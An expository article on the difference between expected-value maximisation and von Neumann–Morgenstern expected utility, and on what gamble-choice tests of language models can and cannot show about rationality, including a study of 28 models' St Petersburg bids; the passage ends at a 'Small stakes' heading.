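# Expected-value maximisation and von Neumann–Morgenstern rationality in evaluations of language models

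## Expected value, expected utility and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Researchers often study decision-making in language models by asking them to choose between gambles. A typical item offers $40 for sure, or a coin flip that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. The flip pays $50 on average, so many test designers count it as the rational answer and the $40 as a mistake. Whether taking the $40 is a mistake depends on the theory of rational choice behind the scoring. The standard theory for choices with known probabilities is expected utility theory, which rests on four conditions called the von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) axioms. A chooser can satisfy all four while taking the $40.

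### Two averages

Decision theorists use the word "lottery" for a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, applies it to any option whose probabilities the chooser knows, or finds it suitable to treat as known. Surgery that has worked for 99% of a million similar patients would qualify. A sure thing, such as the $40, is also a lottery, with a single outcome that has probability 1.

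Take a lottery L that pays x₁, x₂, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. Its expected value (EV) is the probability-weighted average of the payoffs:

EV(L) = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

Its expected utility (EU) is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of those payoffs:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The function u assigns each payoff a number for how good the chooser finds it. The coin flip has an EV of ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50. Calculating its EU requires specifying u, which need not rise in proportion to the dollars.

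The distinction dates back to at least 1738, when the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli argued that an extra ducat matters less to a person the richer they already are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives his example of a ticket that costs 9,000 ducats and has a 50% chance of paying 20,000 ducats and a 50% chance of paying nothing. Buying it makes sense for a rich man but not for a pauper, although its EV is 10,000 ducats for both.

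Bernoulli proposed measuring utility u by the logarithm of a person's total possessions. A buyer with wealth w ends up with either w + 11,000 or w − 9,000 ducats. Under this u, buying has the higher expected utility when (w + 11,000)(w − 9,000) is greater than w², which holds for any w above 49,500 ducats. Someone with 30,000 ducats who refuses the ticket gives up 1,000 ducats of expected value but, on Bernoulli's theory, makes no error.

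### The four axioms

Bernoulli started from a utility function and used it to recommend choices. Two centuries later, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern started instead from preferences between lotteries and asked which conditions on those preferences guarantee that a suitable utility function exists.

Some notation first. A ≽ B means that the chooser finds A at least as good as B, A ≻ B means that the chooser strictly prefers A, and A ∼ B means that the chooser finds them equally good. The expression pA + (1 − p)B stands for the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise, where A and B may themselves be lotteries. Textbooks usually state the axioms like this:

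1. Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both).
2. Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
3. Continuity: if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then there is a probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, for which pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B.
4. Independence: for any C, and any p above 0 and up to 1, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.

A chooser is VNM-rational if its preferences satisfy all four.

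Completeness means that the chooser can compare any two lotteries, with ties allowed. This is a strong demand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* asks whether anyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also acknowledged that completeness is open to doubt, and remarked that a theory without it is possible but leads to a more complicated, many-dimensional notion of utility.

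Transitivity rules out cyclic preferences, such as preferring B to A, C to B and A to C. The usual defence of transitivity is the money-pump argument. Someone with these preferences would swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A, ending up with A again and less money.

Continuity means that no outcome is so good or so bad that changes in its probability stop mattering. People sometimes object that they would not accept any chance of death, however small, for £10. Stefánsson replies that they would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note, even though crossing carries a small chance of death.

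Independence takes longer to explain, and it does most of the work. Suppose that a chooser prefers the $40 to the coin flip. Now a die roll comes first: on a six the chooser gets whichever of the two it picked, and on any other number it gets $10 regardless. The $10 branch is identical whichever option the chooser picks, so it gives no reason to switch, and the chooser should still pick the $40. (Common-ratio pairs, a standard way to catch violations of this axiom, use the same construction with nothing in place of the $10.)

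Stefánsson lists a fifth axiom, which textbooks often leave unstated. Two lotteries count as equally good if they give every outcome the same overall probability, however many stages of chance they involve. In his example, a £5,000 prize for three heads in a row has the same value as a £5,000 prize for drawing the one yellow ball from an urn of eight, because both offer a one-in-eight chance. The definition of a lottery used here builds in this assumption, since it includes only outcomes and their probabilities.

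That assumption leaves out the possibility that a person enjoys or dislikes gambling itself, apart from anything the gamble pays. Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered this possibility and concluded that it could not be stated within their axioms without contradiction. Expected utility theory therefore explains risk aversion by how much a chooser values different amounts of money, not by a separate distaste for chance.

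(Their own list of axioms looks different from the textbook one. It has two conditions on ordering, four on how preference interacts with mixing, and two on the algebra of mixing.)

Nothing in the four axioms mentions money, and nothing in them mentions an average. Averages enter only through the theorem that follows from them.

### The representation theorem

The theorem is this: a chooser's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is some function u on outcomes such that, for all lotteries A and B,

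A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B).

The proof constructs u from the axioms, as the $40 item illustrates. Let $0 be the worst outcome and $100 the best, with u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1. Then u(40) is the probability p at which the chooser is indifferent between a sure $40 and a gamble that pays $100 with probability p and nothing otherwise. Continuity guarantees that such a p exists. If the chooser is indifferent at p = 0.63, for example, then u(40) = 0.63.

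Every other payoff can be matched in the same way to a chance of $100 that the chooser finds equally good. The independence axiom lets us replace each payoff in any lottery with its matching chance. The result is a two-stage lottery whose only prizes are $100 and $0, which reduces to a single overall chance of $100. That chance is the probability-weighted average of the u values, which is the expected utility. Since the chooser prefers a higher chance of $100, it prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. The coin flip gives this chooser a 0.5 chance of $100, and the $40 is as good to it as a 0.63 chance, so it prefers the $40.

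Conversely, suppose someone ranks lotteries by the expectation of some u. Mixing A and B with the same C adds the same term, (1 − p)EU(C), to both sides of the comparison. The term cancels, so the ranking of A and B is unchanged, as the independence axiom requires. Completeness and transitivity hold because real numbers are ordered, and continuity holds because the EU of a mixture varies continuously with p.

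An observer derives the utility function u from the chooser's preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had "practically defined" numerical utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". Stefánsson writes that a preference "can be represented as" maximising expected utility because the theorem does not imply that the chooser computes u or is aware of it. A language model could therefore be VNM-rational without any table of utilities in its weights.

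The preferences also do not determine a unique utility function. If u represents them, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. The scale and zero point are therefore conventional, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and who is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a ¾ chance of Cardiff and a ¼ chance of Amsterdam. Utilities of 0, ¾ and 1 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff represent these preferences, and so do 1, 4 and 5.

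Utilities can't be replaced with just any numbers that keep the outcomes in the same order, because the new numbers may change which option has the higher expected utility. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the chance of rain is 60%, and the outcomes "dry without an umbrella", "dry with an umbrella" and "wet" have utilities of 10, 5 and 0. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 4. Changing the utilities to 8, 4 and 2 keeps the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, at 4.4 compared with 4.

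Similarly, two agents can agree that more money is always better and still disagree about the coin flip, because a ranking of sure amounts doesn't determine how far apart the amounts are in utility.

### Risk attitude as the shape of u

Suppose u(x) = √x, where x is the amount won in dollars. The coin flip then has an expected utility of ½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5. The sure $40 has a utility of √40, about 6.32, so it is the better choice for this chooser.

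The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure amount that the chooser finds exactly as good as the lottery, so it solves u(CE) = EU(L). For the flip, √CE = 5, so the certainty equivalent is $25. The risk premium is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent, here $50 − $25 = $25. It is the most expected value the chooser would give up to avoid the risk.

A chooser is risk-averse if it values lotteries below their expected value, risk-neutral if it values them at their expected value, and risk-seeking if it values them above it. In expected utility theory the curvature of u determines which of these applies:

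| Utility function | Shape | EU of the flip | Utility of $40 | Certainty equivalent of the flip | Risk premium | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u(x) = √x | bends downward (concave) | 5 | 6.32 | $25 | $25 | $40 |
| u(x) = x | straight line | 50 | 40 | $50 | $0 | flip |
| u(x) = x² | bends upward (convex) | 5,000 | 1,600 | $70.71 | −$20.71 | flip |

All three choosers are VNM-rational. A concave u produces risk aversion because a loss from a given point lowers utility more than an equal gain raises it. With √x, the first $50 is worth 7.07 units of utility and the next $50 only 2.93, so someone who gives up a sure $50 for the flip risks losing 7.07 for an equal chance of gaining 2.93.

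The numbers in the "EU" column cannot be compared across rows, since each u has its own arbitrary scale. The same problem affects any attempt to measure risk aversion by the second derivative u″ alone: doubling u doubles u″ without changing a single preference. The economists Kenneth Arrow and John W. Pratt dealt with this by dividing by the slope. Their coefficient of absolute risk aversion is

A(x) = −u″(x) / u′(x)

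A constant that multiplies u now cancels out, and a constant added to u disappears in the derivatives. For u(x) = √x the coefficient is 1/(2x), so a chooser with this utility function is less averse to a gamble of a given size the more money it has. Multiplying A(x) by x gives the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is ½ for the square root at every x, 1 for Bernoulli's logarithm, and 0 for a straight line.

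For a small gamble with an average gain of zero and variance σ², the risk premium in dollars is roughly ½σ²A(x). If the √x chooser has $100 in total and faces an even chance of gaining or losing $10, the variance is 100 and A(100) is 0.005, so the formula gives a premium of 25 cents (the exact figure is 25.06 cents). The premium shrinks with the square of the stakes, which is one of the better arguments for choosing by expected value when stakes are small.

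Ranking lotteries by expected utility is the same as ranking them by expected value exactly when utility is an increasing linear function of money. If u(x) = ax + b with a positive, then EU(L) = a·EV(L) + b, so the two rankings agree. Conversely, someone who ranks every lottery by EV must be indifferent between a sure $x and an x% chance of $100, for every x from 0 to 100. By the construction above, this puts u(x) at x/100 of the way from u(0) to u(100), which is a straight line. Maximising expected value is therefore one of infinitely many ways to be VNM-rational.

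### How the two come to be confused

By the theorem, a VNM-rational chooser maximises the expected value of utility. Omitting "of utility" makes this statement false, even though it still sounds like the same claim.

*Expected utility*, a page by Fabiano, RobertM and colleagues on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), defines expected utility as "the expected value in terms of the utility produced by an action". The definition is right, but a reader who remembers only "the expected value" will have the wrong concept. The theorem establishes that some function u exists. The mistake is to treat the dollar amounts printed in the question as that function, which is tempting because they are already numbers and need no further measurement.

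Von Neumann and Morgenstern's book may have contributed to the confusion between expected utility and expected money. Early in the book, they assume that everyone in the economy aims at money, and that money is identical, "even in the quantitative sense", with whatever satisfaction or utility each person wants. They openly call this a simplification, made so that they can concentrate on the theory of games. The axioms a few pages later don't depend on it, and in discussing them they mention Bernoulli's logarithm as one way of defining utility. But a reader who carries the simplification over into the axioms will conclude that rational choosers maximise expected dollars.

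Two faulty inferences follow from the slip, and they run in opposite directions.

A model that takes the $40 departs from expected-value maximisation, but that does not show its preferences are irrational. The √x chooser also takes the $40, and it satisfies every axiom. No single choice between two different lotteries can violate the four axioms, because some u always gives the chosen lottery the higher expected utility. Even choosing $10 over $20 satisfies them if u decreases with money. To count that choice as an error, a tester must also assume that more money is better. The same assumption makes it an error to choose a dominated lottery, which is one that offers no better chance of reaching any payoff level and a worse chance of reaching some.

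The axioms remain controversial as requirements of rationality, but rejecting them because of risk aversion would not rescue the inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts risk aversion among four major challenges to the claim that expected utility theory covers all rational preferences. Proponents of this challenge think that no choice of u can capture some reasonable kinds of risk aversion, so they would permit more departures from expected value than the axioms do.

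Picking the higher-EV option on every test item also doesn't show that a model's preferences satisfy the axioms. The axioms constrain how all of a chooser's preferences fit together, but a test score covers only the choices tested. Suppose a model takes the coin flip when the question mentions the flip first, and the $40 when it mentions the $40 first. Unless the model is indifferent between them, these answers contradict each other, yet a test that always prints the flip first would give the model full marks.

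## Which choices the axioms allow and which they forbid

A tester who marks the sure $40 as irrational relies on an argument, usually without stating it. In full it runs:

1. A rational chooser's preferences satisfy the four axioms.
2. A chooser whose preferences satisfy the four axioms ranks lotteries by the expectation of some utility function u.
3. This u is a rising straight line, so each extra dollar adds the same amount of utility.
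4. Therefore a rational chooser ranks lotteries by expected value, and a chooser that takes the $40 over the coin flip is irrational.

The argument is valid. Premise 1 is a philosophical claim that some decision theorists reject, and premise 2 is the representation theorem. Premise 3 usually goes unstated, but without it, premises 1 and 2 imply only that a rational chooser maximises the expected value of some quantity.

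The axioms don't imply premise 3, because the √x chooser satisfies all four and its utility function is curved. Assuming that more money is better doesn't make it straight, since √x also rises with money. To get a straight line, the tester has to assume risk neutrality, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

The axioms apply in full to a choice that someone faces only once. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, credit von Neumann and Morgenstern with deriving the expected utility rule from principles that make "no reference to long-run considerations". Some people would defend premise 3 by pointing to the long run, but that defence isn't part of the theory. Someone who faces the $40 item a thousand times and always takes the flip will almost certainly end up richer than someone who always takes the $40, which may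 be a good reason to take the flip a thousand times.

### What a single choice can show

If the tester assumes that more money is better, so that u always increases with money, the only single choices that are mistakes are choices of a dominated option.

Write P(L ≥ x) for the probability that lottery L pays at least x. List every payoff that either lottery can give, from lowest to highest, as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. The chooser is sure of at least u(x₁), and each step up the list adds some utility with the probability of getting that far:

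EU(L) = u(x₁) + P(L ≥ x₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + P(L ≥ xₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

This is the ordinary expected utility formula with its terms rearranged. If u is increasing, every square bracket is positive. If A dominates B, the probability multiplying each bracket is at least as high for A as for B, and higher for at least one bracket, so EU(A) is greater than EU(B) for every increasing u.

Now suppose that A and B are different lotteries and neither dominates the other. Then A must offer a better chance than B of reaching some payoff level s, and B must offer a better chance than A of reaching some other level t. Take a utility function that jumps at s and otherwise rises very gently:

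u(x) = εx, plus 1 if x is at least s

Here ε is a small positive number. The difference in expected utility is

EU(A) − EU(B) = [P(A ≥ s) − P(B ≥ s)] + ε[EV(A) − EV(B)]

The first bracket is positive because of how we picked s. The second may be negative, but the first outweighs it when ε is small enough, so this u favours A. Putting the jump at t instead gives an increasing u that favours B.

The proof in MIT's *Stochastic Dominance*, a chapter of microeconomics lecture notes, uses a u that is flat except for the jump, so the chooser is indifferent between many amounts of money. Lecture notes from Princeton avoid this indifference with a u that is steep over the payoffs where the favoured lottery does better and nearly flat elsewhere.

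For the $40 item, if the jump is at $40 and ε is 0.01, the sure $40 has a utility of 1.4 and the flip has an expected utility of ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1. A person might have roughly this utility function if the last bus home costs $40. If the fare were $100, they should take the flip.

A tester who sees only one choice can call it a mistake only if the chooser took a dominated option, such as a sure $40 when the alternative was a coin flip that pays $100 on heads and $40 on tails. A dominated option always has the lower expected value, because u(x) = x is one of the increasing utility functions. The reverse is false, as the Princeton notes point out, because someone with an increasing, concave u can prefer a safer lottery with a lower expected value. An answer key based on expected value therefore marks down every dominated choice, but it also marks down some choices that the axioms allow, and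 the total score doesn't separate the two.

*Exceeding Expectations* (2018), a philosophical paper that proposes dominance as a general theory of rational choice, explores a complication. A chooser's total payoff is what matters, and a test item describes only a small part of it. If the chooser is very uncertain about the rest of that total, adding this uncertainty to both options can give the one with the higher expected value the better chance of reaching every level of the total, even though it dominated nothing when considered alone. Some refusals of higher expected value may therefore be mistakes after all. But the argument needs sufficient background uncertainty, and a prompt about a $40 gamble gives no reason to think that a language model has any.

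### Combinations that no utility function fits

The axioms start to exclude things once there are several choices to compare. The simplest forbidden combination is a cycle. Consider three lotteries that pay nothing unless they win:

- A pays $400 with probability 0.50.
- B pays $450 with probability 0.42.
- C pays $500 with probability 0.34.

Lotteries A, B and C offer successively bigger prizes, but the chance of winning falls by eight percentage points at each step. A chooser takes the bigger prize when the chances differ by ten points or less, and otherwise takes the better chance. It therefore picks B over A and C over B, but A over C, because those two differ by sixteen points. No lottery dominates another, so each choice on its own fits some increasing utility function u, but no single u fits all three, because that would require EU(A) > EU(C) > EU(B) > EU(A).

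(A cycle of forced choices is only evidence of a cycle of preferences. A chooser that finds all three lotteries equally good may pick any of them, and its picks will sometimes form a cycle by chance.)

Transitivity rules out cycles. Violations of independence are less obvious, and the standard example is a common-ratio pair that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made famous. The first choice is between 3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000. The second divides both probabilities by four, giving a choice between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. The second choice is like the first, except that the chooser has only a one-in-four chance of getting the option it picked.

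| Chooser | 3,000 for sure or 4,000 at 0.80 | 3,000 at 0.25 or 4,000 at 0.20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranks by expected value | 3,000 against 3,200: takes the 4,000 gamble | 750 against 800: takes the 4,000 gamble |
| Has utility √x | 54.8 against 50.6: takes the sure 3,000 | 13.7 against 12.6: takes the 3,000 gamble |

Both choosers satisfy the axioms. Now suppose that someone takes the sure 3,000 and then the 20% chance of 4,000. Set u(0) = 0, which we can do because the zero point of utility is arbitrary. Taking the sure 3,000 means that

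u(3,000) > 0.80 × u(4,000)

Taking the 20% chance of 4,000 means that

0.20 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000)

Multiplying both sides by four gives 0.80 × u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first inequality. This holds whatever the shape of u, even if u does not increase, so no utility function produces both choices. The opposite switch, from the 80% chance of 4,000 to the 25% chance of 3,000, leads to the same contradiction with the signs reversed.

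On this pair of choices, a less coherent chooser can get a higher EV-agreement score, which is the share of choices that match the option with the higher expected value. The chooser that switches scores one out of two even though its choices contradict each other, while the √x chooser, whose choices are consistent, scores zero.

People often switch. Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 respondents both questions, with hypothetical prizes in Israeli pounds, and reported the answers in *Prospect Theory* (1979). Of these respondents, 80% chose the sure 3,000 and 65% chose the 20% chance of 4,000, so at least 45% must have chosen both. The paper also reports that over half violated expected utility theory on this pair of questions.

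### Axioms that forced choices hardly test

Violations of completeness or continuity are much harder to detect. Tversky and Kahneman call both technical assumptions, in contrast to the substantive ones.

Completeness fails when a chooser neither prefers one of two lotteries nor finds them equally good. A model that must print A or B will print one of them even if it has no preference, so its answers may well look like those of a chooser that can compare everything. A tester could allow "no preference" as an answer, then add a dollar to one of the options. An indifferent chooser should now take the improved option, while one that cannot compare the two may still be undecided. But this test assumes that the model's report of having no preference is accurate.

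Continuity requires that a certain probability exist, but a test can try only some probabilities. A chooser that always picks the option with the lowest risk of death, and considers money only when those risks are equal, violates continuity because no amount of money would compensate for any added risk. Yet after any finite number of questions, an ordinary utility function with a large enough penalty on death could explain all of its answers. Asking about ever smaller risks only increases the penalty required.

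Different descriptions of the same choice should also lead to the same preference. Tversky and Kahneman call this requirement invariance, and say theorists have "tacitly assumed" it in the way they characterise options instead of stating it as a testable axiom. The assumption is built into the definition of a lottery, which includes outcomes and probabilities but not wording. If a chooser prefers A to B under one description and B to A under another, they have no single preference between A and B for the axioms to govern.

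Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. Of 100 patients who have surgery, 90 survive the operation, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five years. For radiation therapy, the figures are 100, 77 and 22. Radiation was preferred by 18% of respondents who saw these figures as survival rates and 44% of those who saw them as death rates. Different people answered the two versions, so the result doesn't show that any individual contradicted themselves, but the wording clearly shifted the answers. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

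A failure of invariance can also lead to a dominated choice. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance to gain $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance to lose $1,000

Most respondents took the sure gain (84%) and the risky loss (87%), and 73% took both. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The other two options together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether one wins or loses, but only 3% of respondents picked them. When people see the combined odds and amounts, everyone picks the better combination. The two popular answers are a mistake only in combination, and the sure gain on its own gives up only $10 of expected value.

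### The St Petersburg game

The hardest case for expected value is a gamble that the mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli, Daniel's cousin, devised in the early eighteenth century. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The game pays $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on, doubling each time. Its expected value is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

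which is infinite. Anyone who ranks options by expected value should pay any price to play, yet half of all games pay $2 and three-quarters pay at most $4.

Expected utility theory allows much lower bids. If u is the logarithm of the payoff, the expected utility is the sum of n × log 2 × (½)ⁿ over all n. This equals 2 × log 2, or log 4, so the certainty equivalent is $4. If u is the square root of the payoff, the certainty equivalent is about $5.83. If u is the logarithm of total wealth, as Daniel Bernoulli proposed, the highest acceptable price is about $7.80 for someone with $100 and about $14.20 for someone with $10,000.

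The game is also a case where maximising expected value conflicts with the axioms. Consider a one-in-a-million chance of getting to play, with nothing otherwise. That also has an infinite expected value, as does a one-in-a-trillion chance. Someone who ranks by expected value would therefore give up a sure $1 million for either of them, and no probability is small enough to make the chance of playing exactly as good as the $1 million. Continuity requires such a probability. (The proof of the representation theorem covers lotteries with finitely many outcomes, where this problem can't arise. The logarithm has the same problem if the prizes grow fast enough, and a utility function with an upper limit avoids it.)

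In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the game on 28 language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They described the rules, asked for the most the model would pay to play, and told it to answer with only a number. They ran each model ten times at temperature 0, which makes output nearly deterministic, and 30 times at temperature 0.7, which allows more variation. They used each model's median bid. Most models ran with their reasoning mode switched off.

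Most of the bids were low. At temperature 0.7, 26 of the 28 models made finite bids, with a median of $10. At temperature 0, 25 did, with a median of $20. All 28 models could calculate the expected value, since Huang and colleagues had excluded those that failed to. When asked to state it before bidding, 23 of the 28 still made finite bids at both temperatures.

Huang and colleagues tested whether these cautious bids come from the same kind of decision process as human caution. They changed the game in four ways and sorted each model's responses into "human-like", "computationally rational" and, in between, "conditionally rational". "Computationally rational" mostly means that a bid equals the expected value or the most the budget allows.

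| Change to the game | "Computationally rational" response | Models giving it at temperature 0 | Models giving it at temperature 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At most 20 tosses | $21, or an infinite or infeasible bid | 25 of 28 | 26 of 28 |
| 100 plays with a budget of $10,000 | $100 per play | 15 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| Wealth of $100 or $10,000 | all or nearly all of the money, or an infinite bid | 13 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
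| A low-, middle- or high-income job | an infinite or otherwise extreme bid | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

"Computationally rational" is a poor name for some of these responses. Someone who pays their entire $10,000 for one game has a 50% chance of being left with $2, and comes out ahead only if the first 13 tosses all land tails, which has a 1 in 8,192 chance of happening. Maximising expected value leads to such a bid, but the axioms don't require it. The axioms also allow responses in the middle category. Many models there bid the same amount whatever their wealth or job, as an expected-utility maximiser does if its absolute risk aversion is the same at every level of wealth. Huang and colleagues don't treat low bids as errors. They judge bids against human behaviour, and conclude that most models' bids resemble human ones but don't change as human bids would.

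The 20-toss version provides better evidence about rationality than the labels suggest. It pays $2²⁰ if no heads appears in 20 tosses, so its expected value is exactly $21. The full game pays the same amount whenever heads appears within 20 tosses, and at least twice as much when it doesn't, so it dominates the 20-toss game. A chooser that prefers more money should never pay more for the 20-toss game than for the full game.

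Suppose a model would pay at most $10 for the full game and at most $21 for the shorter one. At a price of $15, it would turn down the full game and buy the shorter one. By transitivity, it prefers buying the shorter game to buying the full game at that price, although the full game pays at least as much however the coin lands. No increasing utility function u produces this pattern. Doubt that anyone could pay the largest prizes doesn't explain it, because that doubt could at most make the two games equally good.

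The reported figures imply that this happened often. At temperature 0.7, the median finite bid for the full game was $10, so at least 13 models bid $10 or less. On the 20-toss game, 26 of the 28 models received the "computationally rational" label. At least 11 models must therefore have bid $10 or less for the full game but either $21 or an infinite or infeasible amount for the 20-toss game, which is worse. Adding "Imagine you are a human" to the prompt at temperature 0.7 changed the classification of only one of the 28 models on the 20-toss game.

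A plausible explanation is that models bid the expected value when it is a manageable number and fall back on a conventional small bid when it is infinite, though Huang and colleagues say their experiments don't identify the cause. Making both bids is incoherent, but either would be fine alone. A bid of $10 for the full game is compatible with the axioms, and $21 for the 20-toss game is exactly what a risk-neutral chooser would pay.

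### Is independence a requirement of rationality?

Premise 1 has gone unchallenged so far. Tversky and Kahneman rank the principles behind expected utility theory by how compelling they are as standards. They think invariance and dominance seem essential, while transitivity is open to question. They also note that many authors have rejected cancellation, their name for the idea behind the independence axiom.

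The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to the axioms in 1953. In the usual dollar version of his example, people first choose between $1 million for sure and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the sure million and then the 10% chance of $5 million.

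The American statistician Leonard Savage, who had made these choices himself when Allais presented the problem to him, replied in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) by laying the options out as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| Ticket drawn | $1 million for sure | Gamble with a 1% chance of nothing | 11% chance of $1 million | 10% chance of $5 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $1 million | nothing | $1 million | nothing |
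| 2 to 11 | $1 million | $5 million | $1 million | $5 million |
| 12 to 100 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing | nothing |

In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 give the same result whichever option one picks, so they seem irrelevant. The two choices are identical on tickets 1 to 11. Savage decided he had made a mistake and switched options in the second choice. The general argument for his view is that only one ticket will come up, so it makes sense to compare the options ticket by ticket.

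Allais drew the opposite conclusion. He thought that reasonable people care about the whole spread of possible results, including whether one of the options is certain, and that comparing the options ticket by ticket misses this, because certainty depends on all the tickets together.

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed this idea into a full theory in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She starts from the formula in which each step up the list of payoffs adds utility with the probability of getting that far. Her proposal is to replace each probability p with r(p), where r is an increasing function that describes the chooser's attitude to risk, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1:

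REU(L) = u(x₁) + r(P(L ≥ x₂))[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(P(L ≥ xₙ))[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) equals ordinary expected utility when the risk function is r(p) = p. If r(p) is below p, the chance of doing better than the worst outcome counts for less, so the chooser is cautious even when its utility function is linear.

With u(x) = x and r(p) = (p + p²)/2, an 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.72 × 4,000 = 2,880, which is less than 3,000 for sure. But a 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.12 × 4,000 = 480, while a 25% chance of 3,000 is worth about 469. This chooser therefore switches from the 3,000 option to the 4,000 option, which no utility function allows under expected utility theory. Not every cautious r produces this switch. With r(p) = p², the chooser takes the 3,000 option both times.

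Economists had already proposed rules of this form to describe how people behave. Buchak claims that following one can be rational. On her view, rationality requires people to take suitable means to their ends, but it leaves open how to weigh a good chance of something better against a high guaranteed minimum. Two people can agree on how good and how probable each outcome is and still reasonably disagree about that weighting.

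In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome argues that Allais's examples may describe the outcomes too coarsely. Getting nothing after turning down a sure million could involve a disappointment that getting nothing in a long-odds gamble does not. If so, these are different outcomes with different utilities, and the usual choices do not violate the axioms. But one could excuse any pattern of choices this way, so Broome counts outcomes as different only where it would be rational to prefer one to the other. The theory then needs a separate account of which preferences are rational.

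Another reply is about choices made in stages. Suppose the chooser who switches holds a ticket that pays 3,000 if a one-in-four draw succeeds. It will pay 1 to exchange this for a ticket that gives an 80% chance of 4,000 if the draw succeeds. Once the draw has succeeded, it prefers 3,000 for sure, so it pays another 1 to change back. It has lost 2 to end up with the ticket it started with, and if the draw had failed it would have lost 1 for nothing. A chooser that foresees the change of mind can refuse the first exchange, and defenders of Buchak's view rely on this kind of planning. But a chooser that plans this way will sometimes turn down free information because of what it would do after learning it. Buchak accepts this consequence, while R. A. Briggs, in *Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (2015), counts it against the theory.

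Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raise a different problem in *Risk Writ Large* (2017). Buchak's rule is meant to apply to a person's prospects as a whole, and someone who wins a sure million still faces an uncertain life. Once the calculation includes that uncertainty, no option has a certain outcome, and on one natural way of setting up the Allais gambles, Buchak's model yields risk-seeking choices. This makes it doubtful that her theory explains the choices that motivated it.

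These replies have not settled the matter, so a tester who finds a model switching on a common-ratio pair has shown that it is not VNM-rational, but still needs a further argument to call it irrational. But a chooser that prefers more money cannot justify the bids of $10 and $21 for the two St Petersburg games even under Buchak's theory, because her rule ranks options by a single number and never ranks a dominated option above the one that dominates it.

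## When expected value is the right standard

The axioms don't require utility to be linear in money, but a tester may have other grounds for treating the option with the higher expected payoff as the right answer. In some tests, the model is asked to maximise expected payoff. In others, the sums are too small for risk to matter much, the bet is one of many, or the model is choosing for someone who has good reason to be risk-neutral.

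### A stated goal

Suppose a tester adds the instruction "Choose the option with the higher expected payoff" to the choice between $40 and a flip that pays $50 on average. The flip is now the correct answer, and a model that takes the $40 has failed the task. It may have miscalculated, missed the instruction, or interpreted it correctly and still chosen cautiously. Asking the model to state each option's average before it chooses helps distinguish these causes.

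Neither these failures nor a perfect score shows what the model prefers, because the tester told it to set its own preferences aside. A √x chooser that follows instructions would take the flip here, but would choose the $40 if the tester removed that instruction. A perfect score does show that the model can calculate averages and follow instructions, which is worth knowing about a system that will bid in auctions for a company.

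The instruction has to state the goal exactly. "Maximise your payoff" leaves out "expected", and neither option always has the higher payoff, because the flip pays more on heads and the sure $40 pays more on tails. "Finish with at least $40" makes the sure $40 correct. "Finish ahead of the other players" makes the flip correct for someone who trails by $90 in the last round, even if the sure amount were $60. "Choose the best option" doesn't state a goal. Neither does asking for the most a model would pay to play the St Petersburg game, so low bids didn't violate the instruction.

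### Small stakes

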